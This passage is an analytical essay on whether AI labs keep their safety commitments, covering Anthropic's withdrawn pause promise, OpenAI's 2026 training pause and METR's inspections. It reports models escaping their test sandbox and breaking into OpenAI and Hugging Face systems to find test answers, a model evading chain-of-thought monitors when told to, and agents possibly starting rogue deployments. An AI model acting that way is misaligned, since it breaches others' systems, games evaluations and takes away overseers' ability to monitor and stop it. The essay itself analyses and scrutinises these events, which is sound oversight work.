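- commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures
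- publish any new version of the policy by the day it takes effect

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards and research. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments".

An appendix keeps part of the promise to pause. Anthropic will delay development if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automating AI research. The appendix requires no delay when Anthropic does not know how close or how careful its rivals are, which is the most likely situation and one the company expects to face often.

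The whole policy is voluntary. The board can amend any part of it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as California's in separate documents.

### The case for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, mainly competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

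Thresholds had also proved much harder to apply than Anthropic expected in 2023. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had moved slowly. The higher safety levels might also require protection that no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the strictest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

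Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further and argued that the old promise was harmful. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness, but his argument can be judged on its merits. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, which put enormous pressure on the people assessing the models to find that they had not crossed it. He did not think the assessors had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. He thought a company would describe its models more honestly if admitting danger could not force it to stop.

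Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic would have to stop when it could no longer show that its models were safe, which might be long before it could convince others that they were dangerous. He thought politicians would see the pause as a false alarm, and rivals would attract Anthropic's investors and recruits. A pause might be right in some future circumstances, he thought, but nobody could reliably specify them in advance. He wanted ambitious but achievable goals that staff would be embarrassed to miss. He had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and said that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a main aim.

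Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but changed their minds. They considered three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause when required, keep the promise but use the exception for rivals' conduct, or drop the promise and explain why. They thought the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much its own models added to the danger, and they preferred an openly withdrawn promise to one the company would not keep. They particularly valued the Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and in which it must explain its decisions to proceed.

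They still thought Anthropic could have made stronger commitments. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. It could also have promised to stop training for 30 days after crossing a threshold and to publish its evidence in that time. This would have burdened Anthropic far less than a halt lasting years, while keeping some of the old promise's value as a signal. Karnofsky's objections to an open-ended pause apply much less to one with a fixed end.

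### The people who relied on it

A promise also affects the people who hear it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. In a public exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, taken literally, but the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop, and that depended on whether its leaders would still want to.

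Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said the promise had played some role in recruitment, though less than the talk of not pushing the frontier, and that the company's early statements gave a "much more ironclad view" than was justified. He disagreed about regulation because he thought voluntary policies had been meant to lead to laws. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who had made important decisions because of the promise. People who took a job partly because of it may have little reason to say so publicly, but without such accounts nobody can tell how much the reversal harmed them.

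Critics also said that Anthropic should have seen the problem coming. Competition was obvious in 2023, when ChatGPT had already set off a race. METR's proposal for such policies that year discussed the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested an exception for it. Anthropic chose a much narrower exception. It showed poor judgement if it did so because it underestimated the competition, and it misled people if it expected to need a wider exception but left it out to make the promise sound better. The public record does not show which is true, though Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause, which suggests that at least some senior staff took it seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he never believed in it, though a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had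 said so beforehand.

The most serious objection is Mowshowitz's fear that the existence of worse developers will become "a basically universal excuse" for going forward, however great the danger. Under version 2, Anthropic could invoke a rival's conduct only if the rival had reached a threshold or was about to, and only if Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. Under version 3, Anthropic may reach a threshold first. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must still describe the competition in a Risk Report and say what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Readers will therefore be able to see Anthropic using the excuse, but the policy sets no limit on how large a risk it can be used to justify.

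Given that Anthropic was not going to keep its promise, Mowshowitz thinks it did well to say so in advance, and he thanks it for that. But he also thinks Anthropic broke a promise on which people had relied, made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another, and should face consequences for doing so. Habryka agrees on both points. He thinks the old policy was unworkable, so Anthropic should not have published it and was right to abandon it.

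Many of Anthropic's defenders would accept the first judgement but resist the second, because they think punishing honest retreats encourages dishonest ones. They have a point, since a lab that will lose its reputation either way may as well break its promises quietly. But if admitting a breach carried no penalty, labs would promise whatever was useful at the time and apologise later. An open breach should therefore carry a real penalty, but a smaller one than a concealed breach. One suitable penalty is to stop accepting the word "commitment" at face value. When Thomas used the word to describe the new Risk Reports, Habryka objected that Anthropic was only "intending" to publish them.

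### What the promise and its withdrawal reveal

Making the promise in 2023 was modest evidence of good faith. Anthropic was the first lab to publish such a policy, and doing so gave critics a standard to hold it to. An insincere lab would have hesitated to do that, but it would also have seen that the promise would impress recruits and regulators immediately, while any pause was years away and the policy could be rewritten before then. If 60% of sincere labs and 40% of insincere ones would have made the promise, then making it multiplied the odds that Anthropic was sincere by 1.5. The labs that published similar policies within a few months deserve less credit, because by then a lab without one stood out.

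Anthropic then went more than two years without breaking the promise, but this is very weak evidence of good faith. An honest insurance company and a fraudulent one look the same until a customer makes a claim. Suppose there was a 5% chance of a pause falling due in those years, and that 60% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones would go through with it. Since a lab that never has to pause can't break the promise, 98% of sincere labs and 95.5% of insincere ones would keep a clean record. Seeing one should therefore move an observer from even odds to a probability of about 0.51 that the lab is sincere. An observer who knows that no pause ever fell due should stay at even odds. The ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence because Anthropic had to do something to put them in place.

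How to read the withdrawal depends on what else the lab might have done. Here is one set of invented probabilities for a lab whose promise will soon become expensive, with even odds at the start:

| What the lab does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise and pauses when it falls due | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Withdraws it openly beforehand and explains why | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
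| Keeps the wording but interprets it so that it never applies | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Breaks it and says nothing | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

On these figures, the open withdrawal slightly raises the probability that the lab is sincere. Someone who expects a sincere lab to keep its word might instead give it a 0.70 chance of pausing and a 0.20 chance of withdrawing openly. If the insincere lab's chances stay the same, the withdrawal would then lower the probability of sincerity to 0.36. The dispute is therefore about whether an honest company would keep a promise it had come to think harmful. Karnofsky thinks it should not. Many people who relied on the promise valued it because it was supposed to hold even if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds.

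The withdrawal also does not help rule out self-serving belief, because leaders who had persuaded themselves that the world needed them in the AI race would have given the same reasons for it.

Anthropic was less open about the change than it looked. It announced the change two weeks after reporting that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, so the old rules were about to matter. Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pressing for the change the next month. When Anthropic republished its "public commitment" that May, some of its staff were already working to replace it. Thomas said there was no single moment of decision, and the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release, but a lab can say that it is reconsidering a promise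 before it has decided. For about a year, people could join Anthropic because of a promise without knowing that it was in doubt, and that counts against the company more than the withdrawal itself.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure on risk assessors is evidence of candour, because a lab managing its image would be unlikely to volunteer that its own rules gave it a motive to play down danger. But it is also a reason to be less reassured by Anthropic's earlier findings that its models had not crossed a threshold.

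### The threshold of November 2026

The new policy soon had its first test. Nicholas Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

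The threshold would be met if Anthropic's models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year of doubled progress would then bring an 81-fold gain.

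In July Anthropic had narrowed this definition to exclude cases in which AI made research much faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress was steady or slowing. Four months later it declared the threshold met, though a suspicious reader might have expected it to use the narrower wording to avoid ever doing so. The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would admit more once admissions did it less harm, and for the same reason it is weak evidence of good faith. Anthropic also had a legal motive to disclose, because a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out important facts. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR, which had seen the unredacted August risk report, thought the public version understated the acceleration.

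The declaration did not require Anthropic to pause. At this threshold its plans are to:

- carry out ambitious research on security
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats
- assess its models' behaviour systematically
- get better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all this in Risk Reports, with outside review

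According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had already finished one of these tasks. It completed its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic only recommends that the industry make a strong argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe and that even states cannot steal the models.

The old policy would have required much more. Its higher threshold for AI research was also a doubling of the pace of progress, although it applied to what a particular model could do. Karnofsky understood the old rules to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached that threshold, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic could still have used the exception for rivals' conduct, but only by invoking it publicly. It withdrew the promise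 less than nine months before it might have had to invoke that exception.

Two of the duties Anthropic kept may now apply. It must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, and it must delay development if it is clearly in the lead and has such a model or soon will. But the November declaration concerned the pace of progress and named no model. The day before, Anthropic had reported that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold for "highly capable", though it was uncertain. It could therefore argue that it has no such model yet. That argument would be weaker against the duty to delay, which also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow frontier development on its own.

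Anthropic said in November that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic says there whether it believes it has a clear lead, and gives its evidence, readers can judge whether it is following the part of its promise that it has not withdrawn.

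## A pause that happened: OpenAI in August 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. OpenAI had made a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework, and in the summer of 2026 it paused some training. Applying the worked example about pauses mechanically would triple the odds that OpenAI is sincere. But the pause lasted two weeks, covered only some kinds of training, and followed a security breach that would have forced any company to stop and make repairs.

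### From the breach to the release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models got out of the environment meant to isolate them. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

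On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached Critical, the framework's highest risk level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

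OpenAI announced the wider pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever earns a reward as it attempts tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The announcement came after the two weeks had ended, but outsiders had some warning. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

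OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

The status of the largest run is harder to establish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as still on hold on 26 August. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That report covers OpenAI's most advanced models in general and doesn't mention the held run, which may have started then or stayed on hold longer.

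### What stopped and what carried on

"Pause" covered several different restrictions, some of them much tighter than others.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them after the breach, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stopped it for two weeks |
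| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it, while smaller runs and tests continued |
| Training and testing of Astra | Stopped whatever fell short of the new security rules, and continued the rest |
| The prototype mainly responsible for the breach | Deactivated and encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access |
| Other research and products for customers | Continued |

OpenAI later published figures on the effect of the Astra restrictions in *Research acceleration* (2026). The computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

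These percentages imply that the restrictions shifted training from Astra to other models but reduced OpenAI's total by only about 2%. If Astra had been using 100 units, it lost 59.2, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. Those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have been using about 293 before. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384.

The comparison is limited because the week before 7 August was not a normal one. On 20 July, OpenAI had shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It reported a "sharp decline" in reinforcement learning after that but gave no percentage. Also, most of the computing Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

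OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for computing power freed by a safety rule. A lab interested only in its image would have had little reason to publish the 85% figure, which makes the pause look smaller. Publishing it is modest evidence of candour, though OpenAI did so three days after releasing Astra, when the figure could no longer hurt the launch.

### What it cost, and what outsiders could check

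OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much they cost. Forlini reported experts' estimates that the computing power used to investigate the breach had cost between $4 million and $15 million. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the pause delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

OpenAI was more specific about monitoring. Its new system checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each token, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work used a quarter of OpenAI's total computing power, monitoring would add about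 5% to the total.

In Quek's terms, the monitoring is an instalment cost, which OpenAI pays for as long as it keeps monitoring. The cost also grew, because OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A continuing and growing cost is better evidence of good faith than a single expensive gesture. But monitoring also protects OpenAI from another humiliating breach, so even a cynical lab would pay for some of it.

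Outsiders could confirm parts of the story. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the breach. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published a separate report on the models' behaviour, using data that OpenAI shared (METR, 2026). This work concerned the breach, and OpenAI named no outsider who had confirmed the length of the pause, the hold on the largest run or the 20% estimate. An auditor could have confirmed all three from records of how the company allocated its chips, without making those records public.

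The September incident tested OpenAI's new rules. OpenAI had said in August that when the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff should stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes, but that an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. This reflects badly on OpenAI's competence, but its response is better evidence of its sincerity. It paused again, over a much smaller incident, and had teams of AI agents attack its defences before it resumed training. METR and Redwood, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, had not verified the company's fixes when they published their findings in October.

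### Why OpenAI might have paused

OpenAI's framework explains only part of what the company did. A pause required by the framework should have begun with the Astra finding, applied to Astra and lasted until the safeguards were ready. The restrictions of 7 August fit this well. OpenAI imposed them while it still didn't know whether the model was Critical, much as Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it was sure they were necessary. But the wider slowdown began on 20 July, 18 days before the finding, and in its September account, OpenAI connects the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident.

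The breach explains much of the rest. OpenAI's models had taken control of part of the company's research network, and any company would have shut that down, whatever it thought about the dangers of AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments, so it had a lot to repair. If repairs were the only reason for the pause, each job should have resumed once its systems were secure, and many did.

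The need for repairs explains the two-week pause better than it explains the hold on the largest run. OpenAI said it wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended, which fixing the network would not provide. The hold is therefore better evidence of good faith than the pause. If half of sincere labs and a fifth of insincere ones would hold their largest run for this reason, the hold would multiply the odds that OpenAI is sincere by 2.5, whereas shutting down a compromised network would hardly change them. A ratio that high is justified only if OpenAI was otherwise ready to start the run, because a lab gives up nothing by holding a run that was not due to begin for months. OpenAI could strengthen this evidence by publishing the planned and actual start dates.

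Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. If fear of resignations was the main motive, there should have been signs of discontent beforehand and fewer departures afterwards. Discontent was already visible, as several people who had led safety work had recently left and hundreds of employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement. The pause's effect on later departures is much harder to measure because people leave for many reasons. A public statement from a researcher that the pause had persuaded them to stay would be useful evidence.

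A pause meant to keep researchers from resigning would be better evidence of the researchers' convictions than of their leaders'. That reason for restraint could also easily weaken, because OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the less it depends on human researchers, the less their threats to resign will matter.

OpenAI was also expected to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome proof that it could control its models, but not a long delay. A company trying to please them would publicise its restraint, keep it short and protect its products. OpenAI briefed reporters on the pause, kept its customer products going and released Astra 16 days after the announcement. These actions are consistent with an attempt to please investors, though a sincere company with a business to run might have done the same.

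Some of OpenAI's disclosures fit less well. Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. By October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such admissions could frighten investors. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a legal motive to disclose problems before selling shares, which weakens this evidence.

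Political pressure is another possible motive. American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), and the Trump administration was working on a way to evaluate models before release. A lab that paused to avoid regulation would probably cite the pause later as proof that new laws were unnecessary. In September OpenAI instead used its account of the pause to argue that the law should require companies to publicly track AI's progress in improving itself. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a duty to publish measurements is much less burdensome than a government power to shut models down.

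OpenAI probably had several of these motives at once. The pause is not strong evidence of good faith, because the selfish motives could explain most of it.

### How others read it

Helen Toner, who saw the pause as a positive sign, argued that labs should pace themselves by taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they are made to, rather than by delaying for a fixed period. On her view, two weeks could be enough if OpenAI had met those standards by the time it released Astra.

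The results of OpenAI's own tests were mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that the problem appeared largely in tests that asked for evasion, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But better monitoring was one of the main things OpenAI had paused to achieve, and it then released a model that was harder to monitor. It counts in favour of OpenAI's honesty that it reported this itself, because doing so gave critics their best argument that it had not taken enough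 time.

Freedman thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He was less sure the effort would last, because he expected that to depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment inside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, criticized OpenAI's competence over the failure that had made the pause necessary. He told Fortune that keeping track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier".

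Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. For people who want a halt, this matters more than anything OpenAI did to its test environments. In the week after the Astra finding, OpenAI moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so advocates of a halt could reasonably conclude that the pause did almost nothing to reduce the danger that concerns them.

OpenAI's leaders have since made statements that critics can hold them to. Altman told TIME that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to Forkast. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Making these statements required no sacrifice, but standing by them would be harder if OpenAI faced another Critical finding while a rival was about to overtake it.

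### Anthropic's case for not pausing

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. It said these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

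The companies had different problems to fix. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but they had been connected to the internet by mistake and had not escaped from isolation. Anthropic could correct that mistake fairly quickly, while OpenAI had to rebuild defences that its own models had learned to defeat, which took up much of its pause.

Not pausing would count against a lab in OpenAI's position, but Anthropic was not in that position, so the comparison with OpenAI counts only slightly against it. One would expect Anthropic's confidence from a sincere lab with good safeguards, but also from a lab whose leaders had talked themselves into believing their safeguards were good. Independent tests of the safeguards could help distinguish the two.

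In February Anthropic had given a different reason for not pausing alone, which was that careless developers would then set the pace. That reason is compatible with the one it gave in August, which a failed safeguard would undermine. The February reason becomes weaker when a rival decides to slow down, as OpenAI just had, at least in part. Anthropic could have offered to hold its own largest run for as long as OpenAI held its run, with an outsider checking both. That would have been strong evidence of good faith from a company that, according to Axios, had called in June for a global pause.

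The lack of such an offer is weak evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI's slowdown was partial and Anthropic had no way to verify it. The labs had different accidents and different estimates of how well their safeguards worked, and these differences explain their conduct in August better than a difference in sincerity does.

### Rewriting the framework as it took effect

OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it announced the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching the thresholds imagined in it. The timing raises the same suspicion as Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy.

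The order of events favours OpenAI. It applied the existing framework to Astra before announcing the revision, and still used the old Critical threshold when it released the model.

OpenAI also had good reasons to revise the document. The July breach happened during internal testing, with a prototype that would never have reached customers, and OpenAI wanted the new version to cover training as well as release. OpenAI has also now released Astra, which meets the Critical level, the highest in the framework. A successor could be far more dangerous without crossing any further cybersecurity threshold, so an unchanged framework would give less and less guidance about when to stop.

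But the revision could easily weaken the framework. According to Forlini, the old one committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. If the new one merely lists factors for executives to weigh, OpenAI will have kept its promise once and then dropped it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current precautions, from sandboxes for research to protections after release. Describing precautions commits a lab to much less than a rule about when it must stop. The revised framework would be good evidence of sincerity if it set a new threshold above Astra's abilities, required OpenAI to stop training there, and gave someone outside the company a say in when training could resume.

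## Letting outsiders look: METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can have a useful say over a lab's training only if the lab lets them see what it is doing internally. Some labs have begun to allow this. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the non-profit METR published a series of reviews of Anthropic's claims about its models. It also examined models or monitoring systems at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

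### Why a lab with something to hide would refuse

Any lab that admits inspectors loses staff time and some secrecy, but a lab that has misled the public also risks exposure, so it has more reason to refuse. Suppose that half of sincere labs and 15% of insincere ones would admit an inspector who could look at anything and publish everything. Agreeing to the inspection should then, by itself, raise an observer's probability that a lab is sincere from 50% to 77%. If the inspector would clear 95% of the sincere labs and 40% of the insincere ones, a clean report should raise it to 89%.

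If labs can block the report, an insincere lab has little to fear from an inspection, and perhaps 45% of insincere labs would allow one. Allowing an inspection then raises the observer's probability that a lab is sincere only from 0.5 to 0.53.

Leaders who have deceived themselves expect to pass an inspection, so they may invite inspectors as readily as sincere leaders do. The invitation doesn't distinguish them, but the findings might, because an inspector doesn't have the same hopes or financial stake as people inside the company.

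How much outside access shows about a lab's good faith depends on the terms. A lab that sets the scope can direct inspectors towards something harmless. A right to redact might cover only trade secrets, or it might cover evidence that readers need to judge the conclusion. And if a lab can withdraw without anyone knowing, it can abandon an inspection that is going badly.

### From a draft report to a desk in the office

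In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR a draft report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but criticized some of the reasoning as overconfident. Anthropic's report set the subject of the review, but METR could ask for more evidence. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the review relied on, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous abilities. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Such interviews are a good way to catch false statements, but METR had done only one when it finished the review.

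Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have struggled to discover the mistake alone, so the correction is decent evidence that Anthropic was answering honestly.

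The terms were still restrictive. METR was under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed its text before publication. METR understood informally that this review was to protect confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. But METR's assessment was mostly favourable, so Anthropic had little reason to interfere. METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in between. The fixes improved the report, but they also meant that the public saw fewer issues than METR had first found. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

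OpenAI had similar rights over METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said it took out details of another such checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. This time it published two versions of its review and explained how they differed. That month METR also reported in its *Updates* on a narrower inspection, in which a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone at Anthropic had proposed the exercise.

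METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

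None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, since earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval. However, each company could withdraw without anyone finding out, and could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned such changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

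The arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and connects this to the audit pledge in the White House accord. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

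| | October 2025 review | Frontier Risk Report | October 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic, by writing the report; METR could ask for more | METR, using what each company agreed to share | METR staff work inside, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Can the lab block publication? | It reviewed the text first, to protect confidential information | No | No |
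| What can it remove? | Confidential information; it removed nothing | Any non-public information about itself | Material in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Can it withdraw? | Yes, since the review was voluntary | Yes, silently | Yes, but people would notice |

Anthropic gave up the power to stop a damaging report, which is the power a dishonest lab would most want to keep. The weakest part of the new terms is Anthropic's right to interpret the redaction categories, because outsiders have less reason to trust a report when its subject decides what is too sensitive to include. Anthropic could fix this by letting a third party, such as a retired judge, rule on disputed redactions.

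The most recent inspection of OpenAI was much narrower. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents, and in October 2026 they reported several previously unknown weaknesses in it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Allowing the test counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company had good reason to expect bad news so soon after the Hugging Face incident. But a lab risks less by inviting people to attack one system than by letting them question its overall account of the danger.

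### Three unwelcome reports

Anthropic has now received several critical reviews from METR. The first, in May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

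That criticism is mostly about competence. A sincere lab could run a poor survey, although one that wanted a reassuring answer might be slower to notice the flaws. METR's review of the August Risk Report is more direct evidence about good faith, because METR compared what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public.

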